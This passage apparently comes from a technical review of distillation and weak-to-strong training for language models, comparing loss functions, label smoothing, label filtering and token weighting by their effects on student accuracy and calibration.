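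Xu and colleagues therefore combine the losses, using reverse cross-entropy on the examples where the teacher is least confident and ordinary cross-entropy on the rest. The combination beat ordinary cross-entropy in all 12 settings, by 0.03 to 3.2 points.

Reverse KL has a weakness when a teacher is confidently wrong. If a student can't tell some inputs apart, reverse KL leads it to the average of the teacher's logits for those inputs, as a very high distillation temperature does. In the earlier three-input case with one confident error, this averaging made the student more confident in the wrong answer. Yao and colleagues also warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise.

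### Softening weak labels

Xu and colleagues tested label smoothing on weak labels by mixing the teacher's outputs with the uniform distribution. As the smoothing share ε rose, students trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly became less accurate, while those trained with reverse cross-entropy remained accurate even at ε = 0.999. At that setting, a teacher's output of 0.9 becomes a target of 0.5004. When the student's own output is 0.5, both losses have a gradient of −0.0004 with respect to the logit gap. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient disappears once the student reaches 0.5004, so the student is trained to move only 0.0004 from 0.5, a change that randomness in training can easily outweigh. Under reverse cross-entropy, the gradient keeps pushing the student towards the teacher's answer past that point.

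A floor this large leaves almost nothing of the teacher's output, and nobody would choose it in practice. The test therefore shows more about how the losses perform with a very low-confidence teacher than about the effect of an ordinary floor of 0.1. Still, it gives no reason to expect a uniform floor to help a strong student.

The main experiments in these studies don't compare distillation temperatures. The nearest evidence comes from the earlier CIFAR-100 comparison by Iliopoulos and colleagues, in which students slightly outperformed their teacher and tuning the temperature helped only a little. Those students hadn't been pretrained on far more data than their teacher, so the result may not apply to large language models.

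### Does the student inherit the teacher's calibration?

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a bound on how far the student's calibration error can be from the teacher's. They use a classwise error that, for two classes, is twice the ECE. In that case the bound is

|ECE(student) − ECE(teacher)| ≤ √(1 − exp(−d))

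where d is the forward KL between teacher and student, averaged over inputs. If the student copies the teacher closely, d is near zero and the two should have nearly the same ECE.

The bound can't hold in general. Suppose the teacher outputs 0.5 for both classes on every input, and each class is correct half the time, so the teacher is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the student always assigns the correct class a probability of 0.501. Then d is about 0.000002, and the bound limits the difference in ECE to about 0.0014. But the student is always right at 50.1% confidence, so its ECE is 0.499.

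The inequality does hold for the average distance between a model's probability and the true class probability. In that form, it supports the conclusion that a student that closely copies a teacher's probabilities is about as far from the true probabilities as the teacher is. The bound is loose, though. If the teacher always outputs 0.80 and the student 0.85, their errors can differ by at most 0.05, but the formula allows 0.095.

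Ordinary models can show a milder version of the problem in the counterexample. If a teacher is 70% confident and 70% accurate, a student that copies its confidence but is right 85% of the time is underconfident by 15 points. The ShuffleNet student discussed earlier was more overconfident than its teacher because it was less accurate. A strong student can instead be underconfident, which the confidence loss partly offsets. At α = 0.5, the loss raises the student's target from 0.7 to 0.85 when it agrees with a 70% confident teacher.

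In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, Yao and colleagues trained students for more and more passes over the weak labels. Accuracy and ECE both fell towards the teacher's values, so longer training improved calibration but reduced accuracy. GPT-2-XL, the largest student in its family, eventually became less accurate than its teacher, which scored 90.95%. If some trusted labels are available, it makes more sense to stop early and then fit a calibration temperature to the student.

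### Choosing which labels to use

The largest gains on open models come from selecting labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, which they call a neural trust function, to predict whether the teacher's answer is correct from the teacher's internal state at the answer's last token. They train it on a benchmark with true labels, use it to score the teacher's answers on other benchmarks, and keep the highest-scoring answers.

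These are average accuracies on the five multiple-choice benchmarks. OLMo2-1B taught the first student and the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 taught the second:

| Training labels | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Teacher's, chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Teacher's, highest confidence | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Teacher's, highest confidence after five examples in the prompt | 77.9% | 86.5% |
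| Teacher's, highest trust score | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

For OLMo2-13B, the trust function recovered almost the full benefit of true labels, while filtering by the teacher's confidence barely helped. The prompt was part of the problem, since adding five worked examples to it made the teacher's confidence a much better signal. For Qwen3-14B, random weak labels already gave most of the benefit, so filtering could add little.

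In the Qwen3 experiments, 98% of the answers the signal kept were correct, although the teacher was right only 52.6% of the time. Brown and Russell's probe also found information in a teacher's internal state that was missing from its output, but their probe replaced the teacher's answers instead of evaluating them.

On chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B scored 44.1% after training on selected labels and 39.9% after training on true labels for randomly drawn puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues put true labels on the selected puzzles, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles.

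The selected puzzles were easier than average, but that explains only part of the result. Randomly chosen puzzles with the same mix of difficulty raised the smallest student's score from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% it reached with selected labels. But they lowered the largest student's score from 38.1% to 35.9%. Even with selection, OLMo2-13B scored lower with the selected labels (41.5%) than with true ones (54.5%).

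Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had a teacher answer each mathematics problem ten times and kept the most common answer only if it appeared often enough. Raising this threshold always made the remaining labels more accurate, but past a certain point the student got worse.

The stricter thresholds had removed the hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66. The mix of topics also changed, with counting and probability falling from 10.8% of the problems to 4.3%.

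To remedy this, they train a student on the filtered problems and have it answer the discarded ones. They add its consistent answers to the filtered set and train a fresh copy of the large model on the combined data. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 taught the 70-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the student scored 75.2% with plain training, 80.3% with filtering, and 81.5% with the two-stage method.

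The corresponding PGRs are 7%, 99% and 121%. These imply that the teacher and the ceiling were only about 5.6 points apart in accuracy, so small changes in accuracy produce large changes in PGR. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.1 points, or 20 points of PGR. The gain from filtering is clear, but the second stage's extra 1.2 points of accuracy could be chance. A DeepSeek student also improved at both stages, from 62.4% to 71.1% and then 72.9%, which makes a real benefit from the second stage more likely.

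Lang and colleagues replace doubtful weak labels instead of removing them. They train a classifier on a separate set of science questions with true labels to predict whether the student already knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the teacher's label, averaged with the labels of similar questions.

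This was the best method in all six of their comparisons, but the extra true labels account for part of the gain. In one control, they trained the student on the same science questions without using the classifier to choose labels. With the better teacher, this control achieved about 75% of the full method's gain on SciQ, 67% on BoolQ and 36% on CosmosQA.

### Why filtering succeeds in some studies and fails in others

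EleutherAI also tried filtering, but every version did worse than plain training. It fitted simple probes to the student's internal activations before fine-tuning and removed the examples where a probe disagreed most strongly with the teacher's label, usually 10% of the data.

The biggest difference from the successful studies is probably the source of the signal. EleutherAI trained its probes on the weak labels themselves, so the probes could learn the teacher's systematic errors and treat them as normal. The probes also used the same pretrained knowledge that the student draws on in plain training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues and Lang and colleagues trained their classifiers on true labels, which provide independent evidence of when a model is right. Shi and colleagues used no true labels for filtering, but a teacher's mistakes in a long calculation tend to lead to different wrong answers,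 so agreement among ten attempts is evidence that an answer is right. In a two-class task, a teacher with a systematic error would give the same wrong answer every time.

The benefit of filtering also depends on how much data can be discarded. If a teacher is wrong on 30% of examples, removing 10% of the data can raise label accuracy from 70% to at most 78%, and an imperfect probe will raise it less because it also discards some correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead picked the best labels from a larger pool and gave every method the same number of training examples, so their filter could be very selective without leaving the student short of data. A developer with a small pool would have to accept either more errors or fewer examples.

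Filtering also can't help much if the student already reproduces few of the teacher's errors. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may have elicited nearly all of its student's knowledge of the tasks. The results for Qwen3-14B fit this explanation, and those for OLMo2-13B show how much filtering can add when plain training falls far short.

A developer with a few hundred trusted labels from the target task can choose the filter's threshold by a rule that Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe. For each threshold, the developer calculates the share of wrong labels among the n trusted examples that pass it and adds a safety margin of √(log(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted risk of underestimating the error rate. The rule selects the loosest threshold whose total stays below a chosen limit. With n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 5.5 points, so a limit of 10% allows an observed error rate of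 up to 4.5%. In their example, the rule kept 16% of the pool. The guarantee applies to a single threshold fixed in advance, so trying many thresholds requires a larger margin.

The need for true labels is a more serious problem in the situation these experiments are meant to represent, where people supervise a superhuman system. They could supply reliable labels only for tasks they can judge, and would have to hope that a classifier trained on those tasks also works on harder ones. Trust functions transferred well between benchmarks with the same format, but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Lang and colleagues' classifier, trained on science questions, had an AUROC of 89% on other science questions and 79% on BoolQ, but only 48% on GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing.

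## Softening and weighting in language-model distillation

A language model generates text one token at a time, and predicting each token is a classification over the whole vocabulary, which often has 100,000 entries or more. The losses and targets described above therefore apply at every step. But with this many classes, smoothing that spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary gives most of it to tokens that make no sense in context. The model's confidence in its next token can also be very different from its confidence in its answer.

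### A floor over 100,000 tokens

Suppose a developer smooths hard labels with ε = 0.1 over a vocabulary of K = 100,000 tokens. The correct token gets 0.900001, and every other token gets 0.000001. If 20 other tokens would also make sense at that point, they share 0.00002. The remaining 0.09998 goes to tokens that make no sense there.

These tiny probabilities add up when the student generates text. A student that matched the targets and sampled from its own output would pick a random token about one time in ten, and only 0.5% of its 50-token answers would have no random tokens. Top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a limit such as 0.95, wouldn't prevent this, because it would keep about 50,000 random tokens to get from 0.90 to 0.95. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.7 would prevent most of it. Under these targets, the best gap between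 the top token's logit and the others is log 900,001, or about 13.7. Dividing the logits by 0.7 during generation widens the gap to 19.6 and cuts the share of random tokens to 0.03%.

One can also spread ε over only the teacher's 20 most probable tokens, much as SLaM does for image classes, so that each of them gets at least 0.005.

Raising the distillation temperature also softens the targets more when the vocabulary is large. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the top logit is 20 above all the others, the top token has a probability of 99.98% at T = 1 but only 18% at T = 2. The higher temperature doesn't change how confident a perfect student would be when deployed, but it puts most of the target's probability on tokens that the teacher would almost never choose.

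### Confidence in a token and in an answer

A teacher asked for the capital of Australia might begin its answer with "Canberra" (probability 0.5), "The" (0.3) or "It" (0.2). No first token has a probability above 0.5, even though all three can lead to the same answer. But a student that has already written "The capital is Syd" will give "ney" a probability close to 1. Token probabilities depend on the text so far, including any mistakes, so a model can give a high probability to nearly every token in a wrong answer.

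In *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the small open model Qwen3-1.7B as the student on mathematics problems. About 72% of the tokens it generated had a probability above 0.9, yet it averaged 29% on five mathematics benchmarks before distillation.

Fitting a calibration temperature to individual tokens makes their probabilities match how often each token comes next in held-out text. To check whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, a developer has to get a confidence score for each whole answer, for example by prompting the model for one afterwards.

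### Why fine-tuning harms calibration

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) compared open models with and without instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model on instructions paired with good responses. The tuned models were visibly overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects.

Their explanation starts from an earlier theorem that bounds a model's calibration error on unfamiliar data. The bound contains the term d/σ_min, where d is the number of features the model computes from its input and σ_min measures how independent they are. Other studies have found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, which lowers σ_min and raises the bound. But the error doesn't necessarily rise with the bound, and the theorem also assumes that every pair of features follows a Gaussian distribution.

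Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, offer more direct evidence. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions, varying the share the model could already answer while keeping the dataset size fixed. Calibration worsened as that share grew. On known questions, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps but confidence kept climbing, while on new questions the two rose together. The same process makes image classifiers overconfident.

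Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues instead keep all the data and apply label smoothing or a confidence penalty only where the model's loss is already low. For Llama3-8B, this cut the ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

### When smoothing repairs it

Huang and colleagues applied ordinary label smoothing with ε = 0.1 to every token of the responses. These are the ECEs on MMLU, without smoothing and then with it:

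| Instruction data | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 0.134, 0.094 | 0.113, 0.073 | 0.343, 0.125 |
| Tulu3 | 0.096, 0.028 | 0.050, 0.012 | 0.341, 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071, 0.014 | 0.038, 0.016 | 0.353, 0.016 |

Smoothing improved calibration in all nine cases and changed accuracy by no more than about a point. But the paper's benchmarks are all multiple-choice, so the results don't show whether smoothed models produce more stray tokens in long answers.

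Smoothing also takes more memory, because the loss uses every logit. For 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, a standard implementation needed 28,000 MB to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote an implementation that processes the vocabulary in blocks and needs 1,164 MB.

### Why small models gained less

The benefit of smoothing shrank from the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model to the 3-billion and 1-billion ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a large vocabulary combined with a small hidden size D, the number of values from which the last layer computes the logits. Limits on those values and on the layer's weights also limit the gap between the top logit and the rest. In their derivation, the largest possible gap is

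g = ρ · √(D · K / (K − 1))

where ρ combines the two limits. Even at that gap, the other K − 1 tokens keep some probability. With γ = exp(−g), the entropy is therefore at least

log(1 + (K − 1)γ) + g · (K − 1)γ / (1 + (K − 1)γ)

With K = 128,000 and ρ = 0.3, a model with D = 2,048 can't be more than 86% confident in any token, and its entropy is at least 2.05 nats. With D = 4,096, it can reach 99.94% confidence. By this account, a small model can't become overconfident, so smoothing has no overconfidence to correct.

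The argument depends heavily on ρ. At ρ = 1 and D = 2,048, the minimum entropy is about 10⁻¹³ nats, which is effectively no restriction. Qwen3-1.7B has a hidden size of 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 152,000, yet most of the tokens it generated in the experiments of Cao and colleagues had a probability above 0.9. Gemma2-2B has a hidden size of 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,000, and it was the most overconfident model in the MMLU comparison. Huang and colleagues attribute this to softcapping, which limits Gemma2's logits to a fixed range, but a cap on the logits can only raise the minimum entropy.

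The smaller LLaMA models gained less from smoothing, but hidden size may not be the reason. Either way, smoothing can only lower confidence, so it is worth using only on a model that is overconfident after fine-tuning.

### On-policy distillation

Training a student on text that the teacher wrote has two problems. First, a single response per prompt doesn't show the student the other responses the teacher might have given. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that students trained this way vary their outputs too little. Second, a deployed student continues its own text, which contains mistakes that the teacher wouldn't have made.

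In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores it. At each token t, the teacher computes its distribution p_t given the prompt and the student's text so far, and the student moves its own distribution q_t towards it. The usual loss is the reverse KL, summed over the response:

L = Σ_t KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

Students trained on their own text with reverse KL tend to have low-entropy outputs. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) varied the source of the text and the direction of the KL separately, and found that reverse KL, rather than the use of the student's own text, causes this.

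With forward KL, entropy can be predicted exactly. At a minimum of the loss, multiplying all the student's logits by a number slightly above or below 1 doesn't change the loss to first order. This is the condition that a calibration temperature satisfies, and it implies that, averaged over the training text,

H(student) = H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ student)

A student that can't fully match its teacher is therefore less certain than the teacher on that text. If the teacher's average entropy is 0.5 nats and the remaining KL is 0.1 nats, the student's entropy is 0.6 nats. Reverse KL doesn't guarantee this. It usually lowers entropy, though in a small artificial model it raised entropy when the teacher was very hard to match.

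The reverse KL's gradient also depends on the student's confidence. Many implementations save memory by comparing only the probabilities of the token that the student actually wrote. Let q be the student's probability for that token and p the teacher's. The gradient on the token's logit is then

(log q − log p) · (1 − q)

The second factor approaches zero as the student becomes certain. Cao and colleagues replace the whole expression with q − p, which is the gradient of the true-class part in decoupled distillation, with the written token in place of the true class. In each row below, the student's probability is 0.40 too high:

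| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Usual gradient | Gradient q − p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.805 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.005 | 0.40 |

The usual loss therefore corrects overconfidence very slowly once it has developed. The 72% of tokens with a student probability above 0.9 supplied only 2.4% of the total gradient under the usual loss, compared with 46.5% under the new one. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the new loss raised the student's average score on the five benchmarks from 44.4% to 51.8%. Removing only the factor 1 − q lowered the average to 49.1%, so that factor accounts for much of the gain. Three other teacher–student pairs had smaller gains of 1.0 to 2.1 points.

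A low KL doesn't show that on-policy training is going well. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes a run in which the KL became small early in training because teacher and student both had nearly uniform output distributions, with an entropy of about 12 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 163,000 equally likely tokens. The student's accuracy was still good at sampling temperatures up to 0.7 but dropped sharply at 1.0. Logging the entropy alongside the KL would reveal the near-uniform distributions.

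### A teacher that has seen the answer

In on-policy self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher, and the teacher's prompt also contains privileged information, such as the correct solution. The teacher can then score the student's text more accurately than the student could.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies distillation from a teacher that has seen the solution, when the model also states its confidence after each answer. Suppose the student gets a type of question right 40% of the time. The teacher is nearly always right and puts most of its probability on a stated confidence near 1.0. The student learns to state that confidence too, but it won't have the solution at deployment and should state 0.4.

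One paper used two self-distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO, to train Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B on science questions and on the use of software tools. Average stated confidence rose in all eight combinations of model, method and task, in one of them to 99.6%. But the models were already very overconfident, and accuracy rose by more than confidence did, so the gap between the two shrank in every case. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that distillation made overconfidence worse. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, SDFT raised confidence from 89.7% to 97.2% and accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%, which narrowed the gap from 58.7 to 48.1 percentage points but left the model badly overconfident.

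In one case, Qwen3-8B on tool use, the stated confidence also became much less informative. The chance that a right answer had a strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, because nearly every answer had a confidence close to 1.0. Recalibrating afterwards can't fix this. Replacing every 1.0 with 0.68, the model's accuracy, would give a good ECE but wouldn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

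### Using the measured success rate as the target

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, CaOPD, changes only the confidence target:

1. The student answers each training question several times without the privileged information, and a checker marks the answers. The share that are correct is the measured success rate.

2. The student writes another answer with a stated confidence. The developer replaces that confidence with the success rate, and makes the same replacement in the teacher's prompt.

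3. The student trains on the edited response with the usual reverse KL. The reasoning still comes from the better-informed teacher, but the confidence now reflects what the student can do alone.

Eight answers per question were enough in the reported tests. The target for a single question is still rough, since it can only be a multiple of 0.125 and has a standard error of 0.18 when the true rate is one half. These errors average out over many similar questions. SDPO already generates several answers per question, so it needs little extra computation.

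Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

| Model and task | Before distillation | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0%, 0.587 | 49.1%, 0.486 | 50.0%, 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 64.7%, 0.324 | 67.6%, 0.321 | 70.6%, 0.228 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8%, 0.492 | 45.2%, 0.429 | 44.8%, 0.176 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 54.4%, 0.367 | 67.6%, 0.304 | 72.1%, 0.177 |

CaOPD reduced the ECE in every case with almost no loss of accuracy, but the remaining calibration errors were large. On tool use, Qwen3-8B's average confidence was within a point of its accuracy, yet its ECE was 0.228, so the model was still too confident on some answers and not confident enough on others. On science questions, its average confidence was about 12 points below its accuracy.

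With SDPO, the improvement on science questions was smaller, with ECE falling from 0.157 to 0.141 for Qwen3-8B. A reinforcement-learning method that penalises badly calibrated confidence reached a similar ECE of 0.143, but its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 80.3% for CaOPD. Some of the benefit carried over to a new subject. When a model trained on tool use was tested on chemistry, its ECE was 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 without it.

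These experiments concern stated confidence and a teacher with privileged information, so they don't show that on-policy distillation always produces overconfidence. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same kind of training to pass on better reliability estimates from a stronger teacher. But a student that copies a stronger teacher's confidence without its accuracy will also be overconfident, as the ShuffleNet student was. The success rate corrects for this too, if a program can check the answers.

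### Gates and weights for single tokens

Many methods from 2026 treat tokens differently according to how sure the teacher is. One reason is that forward and reverse KL correct different errors. *I-SDPO* and others combine the two, and *ReTaCo* (2026) gives the reverse KL's gradient on the logit of token j, computed over the full vocabulary:

q_j · (log(q_j / p_j) − KL(q ‖ p))

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the second a probability of 0.3 while the student gives it 0.0001. The gradient with respect to that token's logit is −0.30 for forward KL but only −0.0008 for reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore does very little to raise the probability of a good token that the student has almost ruled out.

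EOPD, the method of *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy is above a threshold. The idea is that when the teacher's entropy is high, there are often several good continuations, and the student should learn them all.

Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) do nearly the opposite in *Distilling What Matters*. Their method, CaRE-KD, uses forward KL where the teacher is at least as confident as the student and reverse KL where it is less confident. They treat an unsure teacher's low probabilities as noise that the student should not learn from.

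CaRE-KD's gains were modest. Its average ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers, was 20.1 over five teacher–student pairs, compared with 19.8 for the best fixed divergence. On GSM8K it scored 73.9%, against 72.2% for the next-best method. One version of its gate adapts less than it appears to, staying close to an equal mixture everywhere. It gives forward KL a weight of σ(c_p − c_q − m), where σ is the logistic function, m is a small margin, p and q are the teacher and student distributions, and c is 1 − H/log K for entropy H and vocabulary size K. When m is zero, the weight always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. With a vocabulary of 100,000, for example, a teacher entropy of 0.5 nats and a student entropy of 2.0 give a weight of 0.53. The hard version, which switches completely, had the best peak scores.

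An equal mixture may be good enough. In the *I-SDPO* ablation, it averaged 68.2% on four sets of science questions, against 60.4% for forward KL and 61.6% for reverse KL. But each figure comes from a single run, and the mixture's physics score was 67.4% in this ablation but 75.3% in the main results, apparently with the same settings. *I-SDPO* also weights tokens by exp(−H), where H is the teacher's entropy, so a token with an entropy of 0.1 counts 6.7 times as much as one with 2.0. It doesn't test these weights separately.

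*EGAD* (2026) sets the distillation temperature for each token from the teacher's entropy and begins training with the low-entropy tokens. *DWA-KD* (2026) gives the most weight to tokens where the student is unsure and the teacher is confident. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* provides some support for concentrating on the student's uncertain tokens, since distillation helped most on those. But its smallest teacher, with 0.5 billion parameters, did the most damage on the same tokens when given a weight of 0.8 or more. *DWA-KD*'s weighting therefore relies on the teacher being right when it is confident.

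### Is local uncertainty a good guide?

In *When Does Knowledge Distillation Hurt?*, Sumit, Srizon and colleagues (2026) checked whether the distillation gradient for each of 5,000 examples from a Bangla summarisation dataset pointed in a direction that would also lower the loss on validation data. For 51.3% of the examples, it didn't. The teacher's entropy, its top probability and the gap between its top two probabilities each explained less than 1% of the variation in whether an example helped. Weighting examples by a gate based on teacher confidence gave a ROUGE-L of 0.2364, compared with 0.2365 without distillation.

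The same paper nevertheless proposes a confidence gate for single tokens, which relies on the true next token where the teacher's top probability is low. The full method, which adds a second teacher, raised ROUGE-L to 0.2587. In 15 other languages, the gate alone gained an average of 0.0018. The full method gained 0.0044, which wasn't statistically significant. *X-Token* (2026) found that weighting several teachers by their confidence at each token was no better than setting the weights once per batch.

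In *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested individual tokens more directly. Qwen3-4B first solved mathematics problems as the student. The same model, now shown the answer, acted as the teacher and proposed alternative tokens where its entropy was high. Liu and colleagues inserted each alternative into the student's solution and let the student continue without the answer. They counted the teacher as unreliable at points where the continuations usually failed. If the continuations still reached the right answer, the teacher's uncertainty was harmless, because there were several good ways to proceed.

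They then measured how well different signals separated unreliable points from harmless ones, using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Signal | AUROC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's entropy | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.84 |
| Disagreement between runs with random dropout | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Entropy over the teacher's top 16 tokens | 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.72 |
| How early the token comes in the solution | 0.83 | 0.66 to 0.95 |

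Entropy was almost useless for predicting which points were unreliable, while position was a fairly good guide. But there were only 8 unreliable points, against 271 harmless ones. Liu and colleagues also selected points where the teacher's entropy was already high, so entropy varied less among them and could explain less. The result is evidence against using entropy to choose among uncertain tokens, but it doesn't show that uncertain tokens are as reliable as confident ones.

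Liu and colleagues used the finding to design a weight that rises from about 0.29 at the start of a response to 1 at the end. The weight raised accuracy from 75.2% to 76.2% and from 66.7% to 67.8% on two sets of competition problems, but lowered it from 43.9% to 43.3% on a third. The average gain over four benchmarks was 0.4 points. EOPD averaged 1.1 points below uniform weights, although Liu and colleagues ran it with its published settings instead of tuning it for this task.

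Weighting tokens by position is also unreliable. In the run from *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, the later part of each response was nearly uniform at first, so the useful signal came from the early tokens, which this weighting would have discounted.

Inserting the teacher's tokens and checking the final answers measures reliability without using confidence or position. This requires generating several complete answers for each alternative token, which takes too much compute for a whole training set, but a developer can test a sample before adopting a weighting scheme. The sample should include points where the teacher is confident and points where it is unsure. If the proposed weights aren't clearly higher where the teacher's tokens lead to right answers, there is little reason to prefer them to uniform weights.
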